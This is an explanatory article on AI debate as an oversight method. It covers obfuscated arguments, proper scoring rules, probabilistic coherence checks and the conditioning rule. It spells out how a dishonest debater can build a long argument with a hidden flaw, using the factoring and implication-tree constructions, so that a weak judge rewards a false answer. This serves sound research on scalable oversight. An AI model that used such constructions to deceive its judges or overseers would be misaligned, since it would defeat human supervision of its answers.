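# Scoring stated probabilities as a defense against obfuscated arguments in AI debate

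## What is an obfuscated argument, and why do true-or-false steps let it through?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Obfuscated arguments threaten that hope because a debater who can build them can defend a false answer and usually win. An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed but whose flaw neither can find with the computation available.

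### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Debates are needed only during training, since the aim is a system that answers correctly without one because training never rewarded dishonesty.

A debater supports its answer by breaking it into smaller claims, called subclaims. The opponent attacks one of them, and the first debater breaks that one into subclaims too. They repeat this until they reach a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide directly. The subclaims form a tree, often far too big for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single path down it.

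*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one step of the trace, saying that a software library the function calls doesn't behave as the first claims. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can check this last claim quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

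All of this depends on the honest debater knowing which claim to challenge. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the honest debater, Bob, does know. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number x, and how many up to x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge tests. For x of about a million, this takes some twenty halvings. Bob can do this because he knows the true count for every interval. The 2018 paper's theorem about how much a weak judge can supervise similarly assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation.

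### Physics questions and human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people standing in for the AI systems. The debaters knew physics and the judges didn't. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

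Early free-form debates failed because the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the debate away from its weak points. So the team had each side make two to four brief claims and object to the other's claims, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. Debaters could still exploit ambiguity, for example by letting "the iceberg" include the air bubble in one round and exclude it in another. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient.

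These repairs left a third problem unsolved. It appeared in a debate about two pipes squirting water, in which Barnes argued both sides. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong. To decide that the perpetual motion argument was more convincing, the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

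In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. In the argument trees they published, the early branches don't show which half contains the mistake, and they knew of no easy way to find it without checking every subclaim. Length doesn't distinguish the dishonest trees from honest ones either. Two honest trees they published for comparison were also long, and one had around 30 entries with less than half of it written out.

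This evidence is the considered opinion of people who spent months trying to make debate work. Barnes told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that obfuscated arguments are always available. They had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a practised debater could get good at making them. Nobody on the team measured how often such arguments succeed.

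### A number with no findable factor

Factoring is a simpler example than the physics trees. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. The Miller-Rabin test, a fast procedure for telling primes from composite numbers, shows that N is composite without producing a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that N has factors, but neither can find them.

The dishonest debater argues that N is prime anyway. The smaller of the two secret primes must be below √N, so this debater splits the range from 2 to √N into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that no number in it divides N. If all q subclaims were true, N would be prime, so the logic is valid. But exactly one subclaim is false, and the honest debater has to name it.

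For N = 8051 and the four intervals 2–22, 23–45, 46–67 and 68–89, a calculator quickly finds the factor 83 in the last interval. For a number like RSA-2048, a published challenge number 2,048 binary digits long, naming the right interval is as hard as factoring, because a debater who could reliably say which half of a range contains the factor could find it with about a thousand such answers. The honest debater can't do this, so they guess, go wrong at some step, and reach a leaf with the claim that a particular number does not divide N. The judge does the division and finds the claim true, so the dishonest debater wins.

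The honest debater argues that the test says N is composite and that there is a proof the test is reliable. But Barnes and Christiano point out that the dishonest debater can reply in kind, by claiming that the proof contains a mistake it can't locate. A judge who follows the honest argument down to a leaf will always see a correct step, and a judge who does the same with the dishonest argument will almost always see one too.

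They don't think factoring would fool a judge for long. Checking the proof is plainly much easier than factoring N, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct, while failing to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. They worry about arguments where a judge can't tell how hard a mistake would be to find, like the ones about icebergs.

The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which no one has proved. On 1 December 2026 the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken, with a public factoring record of 896 binary digits. Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If factoring turned out to be easy, debate theorists would need a new example, but the physics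 arguments would still be as hard to untangle.

### Building one to order

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to build an obfuscated argument without cryptography. The debater starts from the answer it must defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process one level down. If the answer is wrong, the flaw may be in the subclaim or in the step from the subclaim to the answer, and the opponent has no reason to suspect one over the other because the subclaim is about as likely to be true as false.

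Their formal logic example makes this exact. P ⇒ Q means "if P then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false. The dishonest debater wants to establish a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and offers two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. To defend A, it picks another statement B, also 50% likely to be true, and offers B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, it picks a statement C and offers C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). These last four subclaims are the leaves of the argument.

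Suppose A is true. Then both leaves supporting A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true, but A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false, and the fourth leaf is true because its premise is that false statement. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true and the fourth leaf is false. If A is false, the false leaf is instead one of the two supporting A, and B determines which one.

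| A | B | C | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has probability 1/4. An opponent who is certain that F is false but has no idea about A, B and C can't do better than picking a leaf at random. Adding another level gives eight leaves, one of them false, and the debater can add as many levels as it wants.

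### The odds of hitting the flaw

Suppose every claim breaks into q subclaims and the tree is d levels deep, with a single false leaf at the bottom. An honest debater with no clue has a 1 in q chance of choosing the right branch at each level, and has to be right d times running. The chance of reaching the flaw is therefore

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^d.

With four subclaims per level and ten levels, the honest debater's chance of catching the flaw is 1 in 1,048,576, which makes the debates close to useless for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that with q subclaims per level and d levels, one would expect to run q^d debates before the honest side catches the flaw once, and the judge rewards the liar in all the others.

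Checking every leaf would work, but then debate would save no effort over writing out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, makes this point with the factoring example, where the honest side has to check every interval and so loses the saving from following a single path.

The chance that a single random debate exposes a false leaf rises in proportion to the number of false leaves, reaching k/q^d when there are k of them. If an argument could fail only by having half its leaves false, one random debate would have an even chance of exposing it. But a dishonest debater can keep k small. Barnes and colleagues show how with another counting example, in which the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals and must estimate over longer ones. The dishonest debater overstates a total by k and splits the excess evenly between its figures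 for the two halves, where it is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. Each random choice of a half leaves out about half of the remaining errors. Once the number of halvings is well above log₂ k, the short interval that the debaters finally check probably contains no error.

Barnes and Christiano concluded from this that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would have found its flaws. This requires the argument either to be small or to stay correct unless many steps fail. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

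### A probability in place of "true"

Suppose an honest debater faces a thousand intervals and knows that exactly one hides a factor, but not which one. For each interval, it thinks the claim that there is no factor is 99.9% likely to be true. If the rules accept only "true" or "false" for each claim, the debater can't say that one of the thousand is false without picking one. It can call every claim true, which concedes the argument, or call one false and be wrong 999 times in a thousand.

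The proposed remedy is to let debaters state a probability for each step. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 rules already allowed this, and used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their method around it, with one debater breaking up the claims and the other only assigning probabilities to them. The honest debater can then put 99.9% on each of the thousand subclaims that its opponent calls certain. The two sides differ by only a tenth of a percentage point on each subclaim, but over all thousand this adds up to one false claim on average.

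## How are stated probabilities scored and checked for coherence?

When debaters can answer "99.9%" instead of "true", a judge can't settle a dispute just by deciding whether the claim is true. If it is, a debater who gave it 98% and another who gave it 99.99% were both right to consider it likely. A scoring rule distinguishes them by comparing each stated probability with the judge's decision and assigning a reward or penalty. This works only on the few claims that the judge decides. The rest can still be checked for coherence, meaning whether one debater's probabilities are consistent with each other.

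### Two proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and let x be the stated probability. The penalty is the squared distance between x and the outcome:

(1 − x)² if the claim is true, and x² if it is false.

Suppose the debater's real belief is p. It expects the claim to be true with probability p and false with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is

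p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the debater's own uncertainty and doesn't depend on the probability it states. The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive everywhere else, so the debater does best by stating its real belief, which makes the score proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes a claim is 60% likely. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and stating 65% raises it by 0.05², or 0.0025, to 0.2425.

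The logarithmic score, or log score, uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to what actually happened. The penalty is

−ln x if the claim is true, and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

The expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its slope as x changes is (x − p) / (x(1 − x)), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest at x = p, and this score is proper too. Stating x instead of p costs, on average,

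p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence and measure it in nats.

Rules that look just as sensible can fail to reward honesty. If the penalty were the distance between x and the outcome, without the square, the person who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, 0.47 for saying 65% and only 0.40 for claiming certainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a rule that gives full marks whenever the outcome that the forecaster thought more likely happens. Under this rule, an honest forecaster scores the same as one who exaggerates, because 51% and 99.99% earn the same marks.

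### 98% against 99.99%

Training with a proper score can still produce dishonest debaters if it rewards the wrong thing. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Their penalties are as follows.

| | Honest (98%) | Dishonest (99.99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty if true | 0.0202 | 0.0001 |
| Log penalty if false | 3.912 | 9.210 |
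| Expected log penalty | 0.098 | 0.184 |
| Brier penalty if true | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 |
| Brier penalty if false | 0.9604 | 0.9998 |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

The dishonest debater gets the lower penalty whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. If the better score wins the debate and training rewards wins, training will favor overstatement. The team's earlier rules, which Barnes and colleagues describe, awarded the debate to whoever won the final round, so overstatement became a risk once debaters could state probabilities. The 2020 rules have debaters maximize their expected score instead. The honest debater's expected score is then better by about 0.086 nats under the log score and 0.0004 under the Brier score.

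Barnes and Christiano chose the log score, which they describe informally as the "amount of evidence for one debater over another". If the claim turns out true, the dishonest debater gave that outcome 1.02 times the probability the honest debater did. If it turns out false, the honest debater gave that outcome 200 times the probability the dishonest debater did. The difference between the two log penalties is the logarithm of this ratio. Scoring by the difference keeps the game zero-sum and preserves the incentive to be honest, because a debater can't change its opponent's penalty by misstating its own belief.

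Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly and the better score takes the prize, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, said he had modeled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

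Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better score raises the chance of winning. With two forecasters and Brier scores, each forecaster's chance is one half plus half the difference between the opponent's penalty and their own. In the debate example, the dishonest debater has a 50.02% chance of winning if the claim is true and 48.03% if it is false, or 49.98% overall. A debate can therefore have a single winner and still reward honesty, though in this example the reward is 0.02 percentage points.

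### How much a small overstatement costs

The gap under the log score is more than 200 times the gap under the Brier score, but much of that difference comes from the units. The Brier score would still be proper if every penalty were multiplied by 200. The size of the gap relative to the chance variation in each debate matters more. The average gap would reach twice its standard error after about 300 debates like this one under the log score and about 800 under the Brier score. Both numbers are large because the honest debater gains its whole advantage in the 2% of cases where the claim is false.

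The two scores also differ in how they penalize overstatement. Under the Brier score, stating 99.99% when the true probability is 98% adds the same expected penalty as stating 51.99% when it is 50%, since only the distance matters. Under the log score, the first overstatement adds about a hundred times as much as the second. The log score therefore suits debates about long arguments, where a dishonest debater gains most by passing off "very probably" as "certainly". However, the log penalty has no upper limit. A debater that states 100% and is wrong even once receives an infinite penalty, so anyone training on this score would need to cap the stated probabilities or accept that a few rare outcomes will dominate.

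Neither score penalizes very small overstatements much. If the dishonest debater says 99% instead of 99.99%, it roughly halves its exaggeration, and its expected Brier loss falls to a quarter, 0.0001. Its expected log loss falls by a larger factor, from 0.086 to 0.004 nats. A proper score guarantees only that lying increases a debater's expected loss, not that the increase is large. A penalty this small won't deter a debater who can win a larger reward on the top-level claim by overstating the probability of one subclaim by a percentage point.

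### Calibration, coherence and informativeness

A good score requires several things of a set of probabilities, and a debater can have some of them without the others.

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are true. A forecaster who knows only this can give every claim 90% and be perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 100% to 80 claims, all of them true, and 50% to the other 20, of which ten are true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but tells us much more about which claims are true. The average Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first forecaster and 0.05 for the second.

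Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Their example of a calibrated forecast that often lacks sharpness is a weather forecast taken from the historical record for that date. Uninformative forecasts are especially a problem in debate, because a debater who makes them can pass a calibration test without knowing which claims are false.

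Stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Coherence depends only on how the numbers relate to each other, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. For any whole number, exactly three of these four claims are true: "this number is even", "this number is odd", "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6". A forecaster who gives each claim 75% is calibrated, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to 150% when they should add up to 100%. A coherent forecaster can also be poorly calibrated. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

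Proper scores already penalize incoherence to some extent. Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever turns out to be true. For example, a forecaster who gives 75% to both "even" and "odd" always gets a combined Brier penalty of 0.625, but would always get 0.5 by giving each 50%.

A separate coherence check can be done without knowing any outcomes. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when someone could profit whatever happened by placing a set of bets at those odds, called a Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to evaluate and train AI systems on questions nobody has the answers to, but stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

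Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained language models with penalties for Dutch books. Incoherence between claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Such answers can avoid the penalty because giving 50% to every claim and to its negation is coherent. Adding a calibration term to the training prevented the collapse. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, reached near-zero incoherence but was almost completely confident on most questions, which suggests that its low incoherence was partly due to overconfidence.

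### Adding up the doubts in an argument

The most useful consequence of coherence for debate is a limit on how doubtful a valid argument's conclusion can be. The probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Philosophers associate this result with Ernest Adams, who built a logic of probability on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes had proved it earlier, in 1966.

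If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

Suppose a debater assigns probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 99% and 95% to five premises that together imply a conclusion. The doubts are 1, 2, 3, 1 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 12, so the debater must give the conclusion at least 88%. If it says 40%, it has contradicted itself, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject can see this by adding five numbers. To keep the conclusion at 40%, the debater must spread at least 60 points of doubt over the five premises, an average of at least 12 points each, so it can't reject the conclusion while calling every premise nearly certain.

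The limit works in only one direction. It doesn't stop the debater who made the argument from giving the conclusion 97%, because a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails. A stricter limit applies when the conclusion says only that all the premises hold, as in the argument that a number has no factor in any of several intervals. Such a conclusion can't be more likely than its least likely premise, so with these figures 97% would be incoherent and the debater could give at most 95%.

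Adams and Levine inferred that when every premise is nearly certain, the conclusion can be very doubtful only if there are many premises. The honest debater facing a thousand intervals can therefore coherently give each subclaim 99.9% and the conclusion 0%. If there were only two premises, each at 99.9%, it would have to give the conclusion at least 99.8%.

The sum should include only premises that the argument needs. If the conclusion already follows from the first four premises in the example, the one at 95% is left out and the limit falls from 12 points to 7. A checker that added up the doubt about every premise would be too lenient, because a debater could add a shaky, unnecessary premise and then doubt the conclusion more than the necessary premises allow.

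### Claims that depend on each other

Separate probabilities also leave out how the premises depend on each other. If at most one of the five premises can be false, the chance that all five are true is 88%. If the premises are independent, it is 88.5%. If they are false together as often as their probabilities allow, it is 95%.

The range can be much wider. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who argues that claims A and B are both true, and that together they show the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater has other reasons to be sure of its answer, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but it has no idea which is false and can only give each 50%. These numbers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50% that both are true, and treating the claims as independent gives 25%. The honest debater therefore has no way to express its certainty that the argument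 fails.

Their solution is a conditioning rule. When one debater poses a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one assuming that the questioner's earlier answers were right. The honest debater now gives A 50%, and gives B 0% assuming A is true. Multiplying these gives a 0% probability that both are true. If A is false, a judge who checks A finds the error there. If A is true, B must be false, and the honest debater gave that a probability of 100%.

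A probability that is conditional on an assumption can be scored only if the assumption holds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which studies probabilities stated by AI systems, treats such a probability as a bet that both sides call off if the assumption fails.

The arbitrage test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compares the probability of A, the probability of B given A, and the probability of both A and B. A debater who said 50%, 0% and 25% would fail, because the third number must be the product of the first two.

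The rule also works for the thousand intervals. If the honest debater takes them in order, it gives 999/1000 to the claim that the first contains no factor. Assuming the first is clear, it gives 998/999 to the same claim about the second, and so on down to 1/2 for the next-to-last interval and 0 for the last. The product of these numbers is 0, so they express the debater's certainty that a factor exists as well as its complete ignorance of where it is.

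### Why nobody can check everything

Each of these checks involves a handful of claims. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) showed that checking a large collection is much harder. The paper starts from a puzzle by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. If A has probability 80% and B has probability 30%, can A ⇒ B have probability 60%? It can't, because the implication is true only when A is false (a 20% chance) or B is true (a 30% chance), so its probability is at most 50%.

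The general method for checking coherence is to list every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and ask whether some probability distribution over those combinations yields all the stated probabilities. Each additional basic statement doubles the list. Thirty statements give about a billion combinations, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

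Some methods avoid writing out the list, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking coherence is NP-complete. A solution is easy to verify once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Part of the proof follows directly from the case where every stated probability is 100%. Checking coherence then means asking whether all the claims can be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

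Checking coherence stays hard even when each claim involves at most two basic statements, a case that is easy without probabilities. The proof turns a puzzle into a coherence check. The puzzle is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. For each point, the proof assigns a probability of one third to each of "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". It assigns 100% to the claims that no point has two colors and that no linked points share a color. These probabilities are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and such puzzles are NP-complete. The same proof covers conditional probabilities, so using the conditioning rule does not avoid the difficulty in general.

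This result is about the worst case, and some structures are easy to check, including claims about pairs of statements whose connections form a tree. A single step of a debate is also easy to check, since five premises and a conclusion have only 64 combinations of true and false. Dragonevskiy notes that checking every group of claims up to a fixed size takes a manageable amount of time, but can miss contradictions that involve larger groups. Suppose that at most one of three claims can be true, and a debater gives each of them 50%. Any two of these probabilities add up to 100%, which is allowed, but all three add up to 150%, so checking only pairs would miss the contradiction.

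Honest mistakes are a more immediate difficulty. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and measured how far the answers were from being coherent. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. Making these three numbers fit requires moving each by about 1.1 percentage points. By this measure, the average incoherence ranged from 0.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

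None of these models had any reason to deceive. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise its incoherence tenfold. A debate about a complicated argument would contain many such links, so a judge would have to tolerate some incoherence from honest debaters. A dishonest debater could then hide small overstatements within that tolerance.

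## Do scoring and coherence checks alone expose errors spread over many steps?

Even when debaters never contradict themselves, a judge can still be unable to tell whether a long argument contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano already used the log score and the conditioning rule in 2020, and reported that they still had no fix for obfuscated arguments. The log score removed the reward for overstating a probability, and the conditioning rule let the honest debater express its certainty that two claims couldn't both be true, but neither rule helps a debater find a mistake.

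The honest debater's best reply to an obfuscated argument is therefore to give every step a small probability of being wrong, and a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument can do the same. In both cases, the judge sees one debater say that a mistake is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other say that a mistake is too likely.

Another of the 2020 rules depended even more directly on knowing where the mistake was. Barnes explained to Filan (2021) that a debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate turned to next. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could do this several times, reach the mistake, and win back more than it had given up. A dishonest debater attacking a correct argument would lose score without finding a mistake, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument usually will too, because it doesn't know where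 the mistake is.

### Honest arguments with small doubts

The disputed doubts in the honest argument trees from the physics debates were small. One tree had about 30 entries with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement that Barnes and Christiano noted on any leaf was about 100% against 96%. They added that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater on a leaf, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

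The log score helps explain such a demand. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater's penalty is then 0.04 nats lower than the dishonest debater's if the leaf is true, and 3.69 nats higher if it is false. A judge must therefore be at least 98.9% sure that the leaf is true before expecting the honest debater to score better, or 99.3% sure if the honest debater says 99.99%. A judge who is 98% sure of a true leaf would side with the dishonest debater in both cases.

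The project deliberately chose judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such a person may follow a short argument well but have no basis for deciding whether a claim about buoyancy is 96% or 100% likely to be true.

Another honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 entries and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano remarked that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular entry. To repair that entry, the debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument to cover the iceberg's weight and the upward push from both the water and the air. An argument for a true answer can therefore contain a step that loses, so a judge can't treat one weak step as proof that the answer is wrong.

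Doubts of four percentage points are also large enough to defeat an argument of this size. The doubt about a conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises, so a debater can doubt each of 25 leaves by four points and coherently give the conclusion a probability of 0%. If every claim in the first tree split into two, the finished tree would have more than 60 entries, about half of them leaves. A dishonest debater could therefore reject the true conclusion without disagreeing with the honest debater by more than four points on any leaf.

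One reader of *Debate update* noticed the reverse case in the published argument about a ball on a string, which the dishonest debater made and the honest debater doubted. The honest debater's probabilities looked just like those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, and so doubted every part equally. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The project team replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

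### One false step in a thousand

The example of the thousand intervals shows why good scores don't help here. The intervals can represent the steps of any argument that needs all 1,000 to be true, when both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. The numbers in the following calculations are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

The honest debater's 99.9% for every step is perfectly calibrated, since 999 of the 1,000 steps are true. A debater with this knowledge cannot do better under any proper scoring rule. Yet the argument gives no support to its conclusion, because one of the steps it needs is false.

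Paying to steer the debate doesn't help either. Narrowing the argument to a single step takes ten halvings, and a debater who chooses blindly will reach the false step about once in a thousand debates. Because reaching it means paying for all ten choices, the honest debater should refuse to pay unless winning is worth about 10,000 times the price of one choice. Under the 2020 rules, the debate ended when neither debater would pay, so the flawed argument could survive without anyone examining its steps.

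Suppose a cautious debater makes a sound argument of the same length. It has checked every step, but it knows from experience that about one in a thousand of the steps it approves is false, so it also gives each step 99.9%. In this argument it has made no mistakes, and the conclusion is well supported. But a judge who compares the two lists of probabilities will see 99.9% written 1,000 times in each.

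The difference is in the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of true and false steps. The table compares three joint distributions in which each step, on its own, has a 99.9% probability of being true.

| How mistakes occur | Step 1 | Step 500, if steps 1–499 are true | Step 1,000, if steps 1–999 are true | All steps true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
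| Each step can fail independently | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| All steps fail together or none do | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The second row applies to the cautious debater if its oversights are unrelated. The third might apply to an argument whose steps all rely on the same measuring instrument, which has a one in a thousand chance of being broken.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the case in the third row. If the rules collect only a separate probability for each step, the debater can give every step a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still give the conclusion a probability of 99.9%. No coherence check will find a contradiction in those numbers, because they would be consistent if all the errors occurred together. To rule this out, the debaters have to state how the steps depend on each other, using conditional probabilities or a joint distribution like the one Brown-Cohen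 and colleagues later required at each level of a debate.

### Why conditional probabilities don't settle the dispute

Under the conditioning rule, the honest debater's probabilities fall from 999/1000 to 0, as they did for the intervals, showing that the argument fails. But they fall very late. The probability at step k is (1000 − k)/(1001 − k), which stays above 99% through step 900, reaches 90% at step 991 and 50% at step 999, and drops to 0 at step 1000.

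The dishonest debater can assign 100% to every step, given the earlier ones, and these numbers are also coherent. Conditioning has therefore made the disagreement visible, but the judge still has to decide whose numbers are right. The two debaters differ by less than one percentage point on each of the first 900 steps, and a randomly chosen step will nearly always be one of these.

The debaters disagree completely about step 1,000, where the honest debater says 0% and the other says 100%. The honest debater means only that the last step must be false if all the others are true. It has no particular suspicion of step 1,000, and if the debaters took the steps in reverse order, its 0% would fall on step 1 instead. The disagreement is therefore a less useful place for a judge to step in than it looks.

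To score this claim, the judge must therefore know whether the other 999 steps are true, because the bet on step 1,000 is cancelled if one of them is false. Suppose the judge checks only step 1,000. It will be true in 999 cases out of 1,000, because the false step is usually somewhere else. A judge who ignored the assumption that the other steps are true would then give the honest debater an infinite log penalty for a correct probability. To cancel the bet properly, the judge would have to find the false step, which nobody knows how to do.

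A dishonest debater can exploit this symmetry by attacking a sound 1,000-step argument with the same falling series of probabilities. It claims to be sure that one step is false but not to know which. The numbers are again coherent, and the judge still can't score the final 0% without checking everything before it.

A judge who checks steps at random learns very little until it has checked almost all of them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge initially thinks it equally likely that all of them are true and that exactly one is false. Checking one step and finding it true raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.03%. If the judge checks 500 different steps and finds them all true, the probability is still two thirds. The judge must check 990 steps to reach 99%. Barnes and Christiano likewise concluded, without using these numbers, that their rules could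 reliably separate the two cases only if somebody checked enough of the honest argument to establish that it had no false steps.

Knowledge about the argument as a whole might settle the matter sooner. The reader who asked about the ball on a string suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether its opponent had built the argument to hide its flaw. The project's reply called this the obvious next step but expressed doubt that the honest debater could explain its suspicion. After working on many similar problems, a physicist may reject an approach because it feels likely to get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but it is hard to break into claims that a judge can check. The dishonest debater also only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge, so its argument can succeed even if it makes every physicist uneasy.

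### What pooling many debates buys

Trainers can pool results from the many debates in training. If they check one leaf in each of several thousand debates, they can compare the number of false leaves with the probabilities that the debaters stated. A debater that routinely says 100% about steps that are true only 99.9% of the time will eventually be wrong about a checked leaf, and trainers will then know that it overstates its confidence.

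The chance of seeing no false leaf in m independent checks is 0.999^m, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 2,995 checks. The same calculation for other rates gives the following.

| Leaves that are actually true | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing a false one |
|---|---|
| 96% | 74 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

When the error rate is small, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the rate. If one step per argument is wrong, that is about three times the number of steps in an argument. Pooling lets the judge check one leaf in each of 3,000 debates rather than read three 1,000-step arguments in full, and the result applies to the debater's habits in all 3,000 debates.

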